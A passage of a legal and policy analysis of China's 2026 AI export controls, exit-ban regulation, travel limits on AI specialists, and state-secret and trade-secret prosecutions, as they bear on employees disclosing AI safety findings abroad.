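The exporter must give details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value. Exporters must also register exports that had begun before 16 October but were unfinished. The spokesperson cited Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as the legal basis. The announcement sets no penalty for failing to register.

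An engineer who emails an internal file abroad doesn't own the technology in it, so the email can't transfer ownership or give anyone a valid licence. It also doesn't change who controls the company. The registration duty therefore almost certainly doesn't apply, unless MOFCOM issues a notice covering such emails. The announcement doesn't require MOFCOM to publish these notices, so in principle it could send one only to particular companies, and their staff might hear of it late or not at all.

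MOFCOM's 2025 rules on rare earth technology were much wider. According to the US law firm Pillsbury, they counted providing technology to foreigners "through any means", including teaching and employment, as an export. The situations in Announcement No. 48 involve deals, which is some evidence that the ministries were not thinking of leaks when they wrote it.

The duty to register can easily apply to a developer's official safety work. If a company agreed in September to license its evaluation software to a foreign institute and deliver it in stages, and the software matches an entry in the draft, the company must register before it sends the rest. Read literally, the interim rule even allows companies to export technologies that the draft would prohibit, as long as they register first. But MOFCOM would then know of the plan and could seek the State Council's approval for a temporary ban.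 Existing licence requirements, including those for cyberattack tools, still apply.

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, reported that an account affiliated with state television announced on 22 October that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. Both had finished within a week of the rule's publication. The article calls the registration an approval, but the rule requires only registration and mentions no decision by the ministry.

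### First publication of a finding

The announcement excludes technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. According to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business outlet Caixin (财新网), the controls therefore don't cover models that companies have already published, and future open releases would qualify for automatic licences. The authorities say they will issue these simplified licences almost as soon as a company applies.

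The exclusion matters most to staff at developers that publish their models. DeepSeek has released V4-Pro's parameters under a permissive licence, so 荣 expects the controls to have no real effect on it, and the same goes for the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max. An engineer who discusses those parameters with a foreign researcher is discussing something anyone can download. 荣 concludes that ERNIE 5.0 can't benefit from the exclusion because it is closed. The exclusion applies to particular technology rather than to a company, so releasing a model doesn't exempt an unpublished method used to train it.

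The exclusion for public material does not cover an employee's first publication of a finding, because the material was not public until then. This matters when the finding includes code or a method that the draft covers, but not when it is a failure rate or a plain warning, because neither is a listed technology.

Automatic licences don't solve this problem for an individual. The spokesperson listed the AI cases that would qualify:

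- open-source release of AI technology;
- computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad for themselves;
- chip manufacture abroad;
- joint research that uses foreign resources;
- work on international standards.

An application is still required, and under the existing rules only a company can make one. Only the owner of code can grant the licence that makes it open source, so an engineer who uploads an employer's evaluation code to a foreign website has not made an open-source release. If the company wants to publish the code, the application process is quick, provided the technology is restricted and not prohibited.

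The announcement lists academic papers as a way for technology to become public, but the spokesperson's list of cases for automatic licences doesn't mention them. It would be strange if a new paper needed a full licence when a release of the complete source code needed only an automatic one. Given the lack of known cases over published papers, the most likely explanation is that the ministries don't regard publishing a paper as an export at all. But nobody has confirmed this, so publishing a paper that sets out a restricted method in full would be risky.

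The ministry's plan to license open-source model releases as exports also weakens the argument that an unpaid disclosure is not an export, because the company is not paid for those releases either. The spokesperson said an activity counts if it moves restricted technology from inside China to outside, and did not mention trade, investment or cooperation as part of the test.

An open release still differs from an unauthorised email because it gives users everywhere a legal right to use the model, while the email gives the recipient no rights. The release therefore resembles licensing intellectual property abroad, which has always counted as an export. The narrow reading is still tenable, but it now depends more on this distinction than on the absence of payment.

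### Whether a leak makes technology public

Colleagues and journalists may want to know whether they can discuss a restricted file with foreigners once it has leaked and spread. The announcement covers technology that became public through open source, papers "and other means" (等方式), but does not define the public domain.

On a broad reading, "other means" includes leaks. Export controls are meant to keep technology in the country, so there is little point in controlling a file that anyone abroad can download. The rules on classifying state secrets take the same approach to information whose circulation nobody can control.

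On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only authorised publication. The owner of a technology normally makes or approves an open-source release or an academic paper, and a general phrase at the end of a list usually covers only other things of the same kind. The ministry also has a practical reason to prefer this reading, since otherwise a single employee could end a national control by uploading a file.

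Even the broad reading doesn't help the person who leaks, because the material must "already" be public. If an engineer posts the code of a restricted agent on a foreign website on Monday, the exclusion can't cover the post, because the code wasn't public beforehand. If thousands of people have copied the code by Friday, a colleague who then sends it to a foreign researcher has a reasonable argument that the exclusion applies, though nobody is known to have tried it. The colleague might still owe the employer a duty of confidentiality. A file that has reached only one foreign recipient isn't public on either reading.

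### Access without transfer

The spokesperson said that the rules would not treat foreigners' online access to a restricted model as an export of its technology, whether they use an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), an app, a website or an online software service. Light versions that run on a user's own device would not count as exports either. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count, although a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

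A developer could use this distinction to have a foreign safety institute test an unreleased model. The developer would need a licence to give the institute a copy to run on its own machines, but apparently not to keep the model in China and let the institute query it through an API. Through the API, the institute could measure how the model behaves but couldn't examine its internal workings.

If a product is already on the market, an employee can tell a foreign researcher which questions reveal the problem without sending any restricted technology. The researcher can then put those questions to the public service and see the answers. This makes the warning much easier to check, and as far as the draft is concerned, it is probably the safest way to give an outsider evidence. The questions could still be trade secrets if they came from the company's internal tests. A detailed set of prompts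 that turns the model into a tool for finding software flaws might also fall under the draft's entry on vulnerability discovery, which the spokesperson's answer about API access did not address.

The exclusion fits poorly when an employee acts alone to share an unreleased model. The spokesperson was describing services that companies offer, and an employee who gives a foreign researcher a login to an internal system isn't offering the company's service. The login also gives access to the kind of information that trade secret law protects.

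### Human control and trade rivalry

The ministry gives safety as the main reason for the AI entries. In Chan's English version of its statement, the measures aim at "preventing misuse and abuse, and ensuring that AI remains under human control". The spokesperson said criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-driven malicious code against power grids, defence systems or government networks. The spokesperson also said China wanted to work with other countries on the risk of losing control of AI. The ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

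Outside observers mostly stress competition. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) calls the draft China's latest step to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its contest with Washington. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it could cut off foreign access to its models, but isn't doing so. 荣 describes a shift to putting "technology sovereignty" first, sees the list partly as a bargaining position for international talks on AI, and traces the draft to the blocked sale of the agent developer Manus to Meta.

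Even Chinese defenders of the draft give both security and trade reasons for it. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the researcher Zhao Qiuyan says that listing AI technologies helps prevent proliferation. Cui Fan, a trade professor, says in the same article that updating the catalogue stops other countries from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies while restricting China's access to theirs.

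A competitive motive explains more of the list than a safety motive does. The draft also covers solar panels and chip design, and a condition based on a global ranking measures a model's position against its rivals, not how dangerous it is. None of the entries depends on whether a model deceives its users or resists shutdown. The quick route for open releases is also hard to reconcile with a fear of losing control, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery fit the safety motive much better, and officials may well have both motives.

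Chan also notes that China and the US were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. A finding about a dangerous Chinese model could in principle reach Washington that way, but officials would decide whether to pass it on.

The ministry's safety reason doesn't give employees any exception to rely on. An engineer who wants to keep AI under human control could still send a foreign lab a tool that the draft is meant to keep in China. The ministries could have provided for urgent cases, as they did in the biomedical part of the draft, where restricted technologies would get automatic licences when a public health emergency or humanitarian relief requires their export. The spokesperson's list for AI has no equivalent for a safety emergency. If a Chinese developer found a dangerous flaw that foreign models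 probably share, it could warn the other labs at once in general terms. But to send them a restricted tool for finding the flaw, it would have to present the exchange as joint research or wait for an ordinary licence.

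## The Manus case and travel limits on AI specialists

In addition to controlling exports, Chinese officials limited who could leave the country during 2026, first in a dispute over the sale of an AI company, then through a national regulation and a reported system of travel approvals. No source shows that officials designed these limits to stop people from reporting dangers, but the limits still matter to an employee who wants to speak to foreigners in person, or to leave China before speaking.

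### The sale of Manus to Meta

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025, and that summer it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was "joining Meta", the US owner of Facebook, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell Onshore Roots*. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) puts the price at around $2 billion and says Meta completed the purchase before the end of the month.

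On 8 January 2026 a MOFCOM spokesperson said the ministry and other departments would evaluate Meta's acquisition of Manus under the rules on technology exports and investment. In March the authorities barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. The public learned of this exit ban from the Financial Times, not from an official announcement.

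On 27 April, the office for security reviews of foreign investment at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. The order was one line long and didn't name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order gave no reasons and referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, as if to stress that officials were looking past the Singapore registration to the Chinese business behind it. Kenneth Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) calls the order probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the 2021 investment review rules.

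Meta cut off Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems at the beginning of June, The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported. By early September, Manus was again operating independently under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It isn't clear whether Xiao and Ji can travel again.

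The order doesn't show whether officials thought Manus had broken a technology export rule. The catalogue had no entry for AI agents at the time, although the October 2026 draft would add one. Officials barred the founders from travelling about a month before the order, so they evidently didn't need to settle that question first.

Moving Manus to Singapore did not put its people beyond the reach of the Chinese authorities once they were in China. An engineer who emigrates with an employer and comes home for a holiday is in much the same position. The case is otherwise very different from an engineer emailing a safety concern, because it involved the sale of a whole company and nobody has suggested that the founders disclosed a danger.

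### The exit and entry regulation

The State Council approved a 19-article regulation on 29 June 2026 to implement the 2012 exit and entry law. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 22 July as Decree No. 841, and the government published it on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). The regulation took effect on 15 September.

Article 4 gives three grounds for an exit ban on a Chinese citizen. The table follows the Chinese text and English translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

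| Ground | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud, or for crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the detention ends |
| Unlawful or criminal activities abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns to China |
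| Violating rules on export control, technology import and export, or similar matters, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM and other State Council departments | None stated |

The ground concerning technology fits AI staff best. The text names no industry, and expertise alone isn't enough to stop someone from leaving China, because the person must have violated a rule. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, conclude that nobody may be kept in China under this provision solely because of their occupation or employer. The text doesn't support the claims by Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, that the rules let officials stop people from leaving if their expertise threatens security and that they specifically target batteries,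 rare earths and AI.

An engineer who has given a foreigner only a plain warning should therefore not face a ban on this ground, since the warning contains no controlled technology. It is unclear whether an unpaid disclosure is an export, and for anyone who sends code or methods, that uncertainty now also affects their freedom to travel. The ground for document fraud requires a completed detention, but the technology ground requires no earlier penalty or court ruling, so MOFCOM could presumably decide for itself that a violation took place. For a technology in the export catalogue, the ban could easily be harsher than the penalty for the export, which may be only a warning if the engineer earned nothing. A manager who ignored the interim duty to register exports could also face a ban, although that duty has no penalty of its own.

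In *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a note from the law firm DLA Piper, Ning Zhou (2026) says the regulation expands the circumstances in which the authorities may stop citizens from leaving. Song and Guan point out that Article 12(5) of the 2012 law already allowed an exit ban where a State Council department decides that someone's departure may endanger national security or interests. That ground is still in force, and it is broader because it requires no violation. A department that wanted to keep a leading researcher in China could argue that the departure itself was the danger. The limit Song and Guan find in the new provision therefore offers only modest protection.

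The Japanese export control centre CISTEC reads the regulation as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if no export rule has been broken. That reading fits the 2012 law better than Article 4, which, even in CISTEC's own translation, refers to a violation and a danger to national security together. CISTEC also links the new provision to the reported ban on Manus's leadership, but that ban came months earlier, so it must have had another legal basis, most likely Article 12(5) of the 2012 law.

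Article 4 covers only citizens, so it does not apply to foreign engineers at Chinese developers. CISTEC notes that under Article 28 of the 2012 law, the authorities can still stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects or defendants in a criminal case, or if another law or administrative regulation provides for it.

### Conduct abroad

The exit-ban ground that covers activities abroad could apply to an employee who speaks at a foreign conference and then returns to China. The advocacy group Human Rights in China objects that the procedure involves no court, charge or defence, and that whether an interview counts as endangering national security would depend on what the embassy reports (HRIC, 2026). The employee would learn of the ban only after returning.

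The objection about procedure is sound. The regulation gives the interview a little more protection than HRIC acknowledges, because the activity must be unlawful or criminal as well as dangerous to national security, and criticising a model's safety in general terms breaks none of the export rules. Handing over a controlled file abroad may break them, since the Export Control Law seems to apply to Chinese citizens there too. But the regulation doesn't require anyone to identify the broken law in a published decision, and it doesn't require verification by an embassy if a State Council department decides the case itself.

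Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China applies the rules only once there are cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Officials are not yet known to have applied Article 4 to anyone who reported an AI danger.

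### Notice, appeal and checks at the border

Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. It may skip this where notice could affect national security, a criminal investigation "or similar matters". Song and Guan count the duty to give notice among the improvements on the older law, and for most travellers it probably is one. But officials would be likely to use the exception for a ban over AI technology.

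The regulation has no appeal process of its own. Under general administrative law, someone contesting a ministry's decision can usually sue directly, or first ask the ministry to reconsider and then either sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling. A person who doesn't know about the ban can't use these options until a border officer stops them, and the officer tells them only what the deciding authority has said to pass on. Without a written reason, it would also be hard to show that the reason was wrong.

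Article 3 requires people to give true and lawful reasons when they apply to leave or enter China. Immigration officers may ask for documents and electronic data to check a traveller's identity and reasons, and they may refuse exit to someone who makes false statements. If a researcher has arranged to meet a foreign regulator, calling the trip a holiday could count as a false statement, and officers might find test logs on the researcher's laptop during the check. Similarly, a foreigner who lies in a visa application, for instance to hide a meeting with a worried employee, risks an entry ban of one to five years.

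### The official reasons

The government presents the regulation as ordinary administration. According to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the regulation aims to standardise border management, protect travellers' lawful rights, and safeguard sovereignty, security and development interests. An official statement quoted in the Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) refers to China's opening-up and new challenges in cross-border travel. Song and Guan report that officials at a press briefing named gaps in the safety of Chinese citizens abroad, the entry of foreigners and the regulation of visa agents.

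Much of the text fits that description, including the rules on travel warnings and the registration of agents. The provision on technology fits less well and is better explained by China's wish to keep valuable know-how in the country. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University told AFP that the restrictions "send a message" that China will act to prevent leaks in sensitive areas. A safety disclosure that contains technology is a leak in that sense, whatever the employee's reasons, but neither the text nor the official explanations mention people who report dangers.

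### Travel approval for leading AI staff

The other travel limits are known only from press reports. On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun to require some AI specialists at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad (*China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, The Edge Singapore). The agencies had notified start-up founders, researchers and executives, choosing them for their importance to the country, not just for seniority or employer. Before then, some private-sector engineers had to report their trips but did not necessarily need permission.

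This account comes entirely from people who asked Bloomberg not to name them. They said the plan wasn't necessarily linked to Manus, although preventing technology leaks was a key aim. They couldn't say how many staff the limits would cover or which jobs officials might add. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions.

Reports about passports are weaker. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites Bloomberg as reporting that companies are asking top researchers to hand over their passports. But the Bloomberg text in The Edge Singapore mentions this practice only for state-owned enterprises and Communist Party officials. The Information separately reported that DeepSeek asked some staff to surrender their passports, according to Prior's summary.

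On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the limits now extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives whose work officials consider critical to national security. These relatives need permission for even short trips abroad. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, relays Bloomberg's caveats that this isn't a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether the relatives of everyone on the list face the same rule. According to the Ukrainian site Internetua, two sources said agencies had already told several specialists about the requirement, and officials plan to lengthen the list. Neither article independently confirms Bloomberg's report.

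In another Newtalk article, 吳 (2026) says the new regulation supplied the legal basis for the later tightening. This is doubtful because the approvals began months before the regulation took effect and depend on a person's importance rather than any violation, and because Article 4 doesn't mention relatives. The State Secrets Law does require approval for foreign travel, but only for people in secret-related posts. Article 12(5) of the 2012 law is a more plausible basis, or the agencies may be relying on pressure and the employers' cooperation instead of a formal order.

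Song and Guan, writing about public officials, distinguish an organisation's internal travel approval from an exit ban, which border officers enforce only after a competent authority has imposed it and notified them. If the same holds at private firms, an AI researcher who travels without approval might well get through passport control. They would still risk their job, and an agency that noticed in time could formally ban them from leaving.

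### What the travel limits change for a disclosure

The travel rules don't directly restrict reports to a manager or a Chinese regulator. They also don't stop an employee from emailing a foreign researcher or speaking by video at a foreign conference, although export and secrecy law apply to both just as they do to a conversation in person. A listed researcher mainly loses the chance to meet someone privately abroad, which leaves fewer records than an email and lets the recipient ask questions.

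Needing approval makes a trip riskier for someone with something to disclose. The agency presumably learns where the researcher is going and why, so if a foreign newspaper reports an unreleased model's failures a week later, investigators have an obvious person to question. Employers may add their own records, since Song and Guan advise technology companies to set written limits before staff travel on what they may discuss, and note that oral communications might transfer controlled technology across the border. A researcher who sticks to published results has little to fear from these limits, but describing an internal test result would break them.

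Leaving China before speaking used to be the obvious way to avoid dismissal and pressure. People on the list now need the consent of the officials who want to keep them, and asking to emigrate or take a job abroad would show those officials that the person might not come back. Bloomberg suggests that the policy may force engineers with global ambitions to choose between staying at home and leaving earlier in their careers. A junior safety evaluator may not be on the list, and could then still leave like anyone else unless a state secrets restriction period applies to their post. But it is unknown whether officials count safety testing as strategically important work, and the evaluator may find out only when someone tells them.

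An exit ban can't be enforced against an employee who is abroad until they return to China. Article 4 stops applying to them if they take another nationality, because a Chinese citizen who has settled abroad automatically loses Chinese nationality on voluntarily acquiring a foreign one. A work visa or foreign residence permit doesn't have that effect. Someone who has emigrated on such a permit and hopes to visit ageing parents in China would have to weigh each disclosure against the chance of being unable to leave again. The ban could last up to three years under the ground for conduct abroad, and has no stated limit under the technology ground.

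Limits on relatives' travel make the decision harder still. If officials approve an executive's trip to a conference but not the family's, the executive has a strong reason to come back and to say nothing that could cause trouble at home. The family also can't move abroad first. 吳 reports speculation that the real purpose is to stop whole families from fleeing, but names nobody who holds that view. No report describes officials refusing a relative's trip to punish a disclosure. The approval requirement could still discourage disclosures, because the executive knows that the same officials will decide the next application.

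## Prosecutions for passing information abroad

AI staff who can't leave China can still send information abroad, but Chinese law punishes leaks most harshly when they do. A leak that would get an engineer fired if it stayed within the country can lead to prison if the recipient is foreign. The main offences apply even if no one is paid, and the recipient can be a journalist or a university researcher as well as a spy.

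### State secrets and intelligence

Article 111 of the National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) punishes anyone who steals, obtains by spying, or illegally buys or supplies state secrets or "intelligence" for an organisation or individual abroad. The sentence is normally five to ten years, but ten years to life in especially serious cases and five years or less in minor ones. Under Article 113, a court may impose the death penalty if the harm or the circumstances are extremely grave. Article 111 has no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

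The Criminal Law article doesn't define intelligence, so judges rely on the Supreme People's Court's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000), which took effect in January 2001. It defines intelligence as matters that bear on national security and interests and that are either not yet public or, under the relevant rules, should not become public. Information can therefore be intelligence even if nobody has classified, marked or listed it.

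An unpublished finding that a model can plan an attack on a power grid easily fits this definition, but a finding that a model flatters its users fits poorly because it is hard to connect with national security. An official could argue that any bad news about a leading Chinese model harms the country's interests. A defence lawyer could reply that harm to interests alone isn't enough, because the definition mentions security and interests together.

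Intelligence doesn't have to be technical. A one-line warning that a particular unreleased model can attack power grids might count as intelligence, even though it falls outside the export rules because it contains no controlled technology. Leaving out the code and methods therefore protects an employee much less from these prosecutions than it does under export law.

The defence could also argue from the word "illegally" in Article 111 that supplying unclassified information isn't a crime if no other rule forbids the disclosure. But most employees who disclose internal results break a duty of confidentiality to their employer, and a prosecutor could cite that breach. The interpretation doesn't settle whether the breach would be enough to make the disclosure illegal under Article 111.

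The interpretation bases the sentence mainly on the level and number of the secrets:

| What the person supplied abroad | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Any top secret item, three or more items at the middle level, or anything that did especially serious harm | Ten years to life, or death in the gravest cases |
| One or two items at the middle level, three or more at the lowest level, or anything that did other serious harm | Five to ten years |
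| One or two items at the lowest level, or intelligence | Up to five years, or a lighter penalty |

Under Article 5 of the interpretation, anyone who supplies material without a secrecy mark abroad, and knows or should know that it bears on national security and interests, commits the offence of supplying state secrets. Read literally, this would turn almost all intelligence into state secrets and make the separate offence for intelligence redundant. The more sensible reading limits it to real secrets that their holder failed to mark. Even on that reading, an engineer who sends an unmarked test result abroad can't rely on the missing mark alone as a defence.

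Under the interpretation, sending state secrets or intelligence to a foreign party over the internet falls under Article 111, while publishing state secrets online falls under Article 398, the general offence of leaking secrets, if the circumstances are serious. The interpretation doesn't mention publishing intelligence that isn't a state secret. An engineer who posts an unclassified finding on a Chinese website may therefore be at less legal risk than one who emails it to a foreign researcher, even though foreigners can read the post. Posting it on a foreign organisation's website is riskier, because a prosecutor could argue that the engineer sent it to that organisation.

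### Xue Feng and the oil wells

Xue Feng, a Chinese-born American geologist, worked for the US energy consultancy IHS. In 2005 he allegedly helped it buy a commercial database with details of 32,115 oil wells and prospecting sites, most of them owned by the state-controlled company PetroChina, according to *Beijing Court Sentences American Geologist to Eight Years for State Secrets* (2010), a report by the US government's Congressional-Executive Commission on China. IHS paid $228,500 for the database, which a Chinese company had compiled to sell to PetroChina's parent, according to ABC13's *Chinese court sentences Houston-area geologist to 8 years*.

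Xue disappeared into custody in November 2007. In July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison and fined him RMB 200,000. The Commission, citing the human rights group Dui Hua, reports that officials classified the information only after the sale. The court treated the database as confidential, the lowest secrecy level, and 15 geological reports as intelligence.

The way officials counted the secrets helps explain the eight-year sentence. According to Dui Hua, they treated the coordinates of each well as a separate confidential item, and three items are enough for a sentence of five to ten years. About 2,000 of the wells were outside China or already widely known. If officials counted the same way in an AI case, a log of a thousand test conversations could count as a thousand items, so an engineer would have some reason to send one example instead of the whole log.

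Two of Xue's co-defendants worked for research institutes affiliated with PetroChina, so their position was closer than Xue's to that of an AI developer's staff. The court sentenced each of them to two and a half years in prison and a fine of RMB 50,000. A manager at a Chinese oil technology company who arranged the sale with Xue received the same sentence as Xue.

The case supports the concern about retroactive classification that lawyers raised over the 2024 secrecy law, and it is much better evidence than the general caution described earlier. But the defendants bought and sold the data, so the case is a poor guide to how a court would punish someone who gave a warning without being paid. The 2025 rules against classifying public information might also help a defendant today over data on wells that were already publicly known.

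They would need someone to apply those rules for them. Chinese courts can't question an agency's decision that something is a state secret, according to a Human Rights in China report that the Congressional-Executive Commission on China cites. The Commission also reports that the authorities denied Xue a lawyer for more than a year and that he showed US consular officials burn marks on his arms that he said investigators had made. China released and deported him in April 2015.

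### Shi Tao and disclosures without a sale

The journalist Shi Tao's case is closer to a safety disclosure, because he apparently thought the public should know what he passed on, and no account of the case mentions payment. In April 2004 he attended a staff meeting at his newspaper in Hunan about a Communist Party document on preventing unrest before the 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. According to a translated judgment of the Changsha Intermediate People's Court, the document was top secret and staff were not allowed to take notes. Shi took notes anyway and emailed them that night to the New York-based editor of a foreign website.

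In April 2005 the court sentenced him to ten years in prison, the minimum for supplying a top secret item abroad. His lawyers argued that a spoken request for confidentiality couldn't make the notice a state secret. But *China jails reporter for leaking state secrets* (Business Recorder, 2005) cited a Xinhua report that the national secrecy administration had "later certified" the contents as top secret. The certification came after the email, though the court also found that the document was already top secret when staff heard about it.

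In *Mr. Shi Tao v. China* (2006), the Chinese government told the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, a panel of human rights experts, that Shi's conduct had been extremely grave. The Working Group noted that the government had given no details of the secrets. It concluded that his detention was arbitrary because he had been exercising his freedom of expression, but its opinion did not free him. According to the complaint, the court also used email records that Yahoo had supplied, so his account with a US company did not protect him.

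Dui Hua describes several other cases in which the defendants' own arguments about the information failed:

- The lawyer Zheng Enchong received three years for two faxes to Human Rights in China in New York, although technical errors stopped both from arriving. One was a manuscript he had compiled himself about how police handled a protest at a Shanghai food factory. The city's secrecy bureau found that it contained information at the middle secrecy level.
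- The journalist Gao Yu received five years for giving a Chinese-language media group in the US a Party document warning against Western values. The Chinese legal scholar He Bing argued that official media had already published its main points.
- The historian Xu Zerong received 13 years for sending a South Korean scholar photocopies of books about the Korean War from the 1950s. The books' 30-year secrecy term had run out, but officials still treated them as top secret.

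Zheng Enchong's case is the most relevant to AI employees because it shows that a person's own description of events can count as a state secret. An engineer who writes an account of a regulator's visit, without copying any documents, could face the same argument. Zheng, a lawyer, was also convicted over faxes that never arrived, which suggests that courts may punish an attempt as harshly as a successful disclosure.

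These cases concern protests, Tiananmen and Party ideology, and Dui Hua chose them to criticise how China applies the law. Officials may well care less about an evaluator who reports a dangerous model, especially since the government says it wants AI to stay under human control. But the elements of the offence would be the same. If an AI finding embarrassed senior officials or a leading national company, these cases would be a better guide to the likely reaction than the law's definition of a state secret.

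### Trade secrets sent abroad

Since 1 March 2021, Article 219-1 of the Criminal Law (219a in the National People's Congress' English text, *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2020) has punished people who steal, spy out, or illegally buy or supply trade secrets for a foreign party. The sentence is up to five years in prison, a fine, or both. In serious cases it is at least five years in prison plus a fine. *Heavier Criminal Penalties for Chinese Intellectual Property Infringement*, a note by the US law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, points out that the Chinese crime covers any foreign beneficiary, whereas the US offence of economic espionage requires a link to a foreign government.

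Article 219, the ordinary offence of infringing trade secrets, applies only in serious circumstances. One test is whether the losses or illegal gains exceed RMB 300,000, according to the Supreme People's Court's *SPC and SPP issue judicial interpretation clarifying criminal threshold* (2025). Article 219-1, which covers passing trade secrets abroad, sets no such minimum. An employee who leaks a test log to a Chinese journalist might cause too little measurable loss for the leak to be a crime, but sending the same log to a foreign journalist could be criminal whatever the loss.

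The best-known earlier prosecution involved Stern Hu, an Australian who ran the mining company Rio Tinto's iron ore business in China. In July 2009, soon after Rio Tinto abandoned a $19.5 billion deal with a state-owned firm, the authorities accused Hu and three Chinese colleagues of stealing state secrets. A month later they changed the charges to bribery and stealing trade secrets, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Rio Tinto Employees Charged with Accepting Bribes*.

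The court found that the four Rio Tinto employees had stolen the minutes of a China Iron and Steel Association meeting and information on the output of the steelmaker Shougang, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Rio Tinto employees sentenced to jail in China, then fired*. *Biz people of the week* (Qiang, 2010) reports that Hu was sentenced to seven years for taking bribes and five for stealing the secrets, with ten years to serve in total, and was fined RMB 1 million.

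The case shows that officials can start with a state secrets accusation and settle for a lesser one. Suspicion of a state secrets offence can itself mean a long detention with little access to a lawyer. The case gives little guidance on how a court would treat someone who only wanted to warn people. Hu and his colleagues admitted taking bribes, and the court heard the trade secrets part behind closed doors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Australian exec gets 10 years in prison in Chinese bribery, theft case*.

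A more recent case involves an engineer whom the court identifies only by the surname Zheng. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Conviction Under China's Version of the Economic Espionage Act* (2024) translates the case summary that a court in Shanghai's Pudong district published in April 2024. Zheng worked on thin-film equipment at a "storage company", probably a maker of memory chips, until 2020. He signed a promise to keep its secrets when he left. He then became a paid consultant for an information company, which arranged for him to advise firms in similar or competing businesses.

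In February 2022 Zheng gave a telephone interview, knowing that the real client was overseas. He passed on what he remembered from the job, along with information he had drawn out of former colleagues, and earned RMB 2,062.40. State security officers detained him that September. The court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison and fined him RMB 10,000, and he didn't appeal. His gain was less than 1% of the RMB 300,000 threshold for the ordinary offence, though the summary doesn't include a figure for his former employer's losses.

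Zheng sold information for profit, not to warn anyone of a danger, but the court's account of the offence still matters to an employee who wants to give a warning. According to the court, the offence requires a trade secret, an act of spying or illegal supply, and a recipient whom the defendant knows to be foreign. Someone who should realise that the recipient is foreign, and doesn't care, counts as knowing it. The court doesn't list profit or an intention to harm the company as requirements.

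The court also counts the Chinese branches of foreign organisations as foreign, along with organisations in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. An engineer who gives test logs to a foreign newspaper's Beijing office has therefore supplied them to a foreign party, even if the logs never leave the country. The public-interest exception in the market regulator's trade secret rules wouldn't help the engineer, because it covers only reports to Chinese authorities. A judge could consider good motives when sentencing, and the article allows a fine without prison.

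### How much of the record is public

None of these defendants was reporting a danger in an AI system. But a lack of published cases would be weak evidence that officials tolerate AI safety disclosures, because China publishes little about such prosecutions.

According to Dui Hua, official yearbooks recorded 4,818 people indicted for crimes of endangering state security from 2011 to 2014. The yearbooks have since counted these indictments in a category called "others", and the group estimates that prosecutors have indicted more than 1,000 people every year since 2015. China has never said how many of these cases involve supplying secrets abroad. Dui Hua's database lists only 779 people imprisoned for any state security crime between 2011 and 2017.

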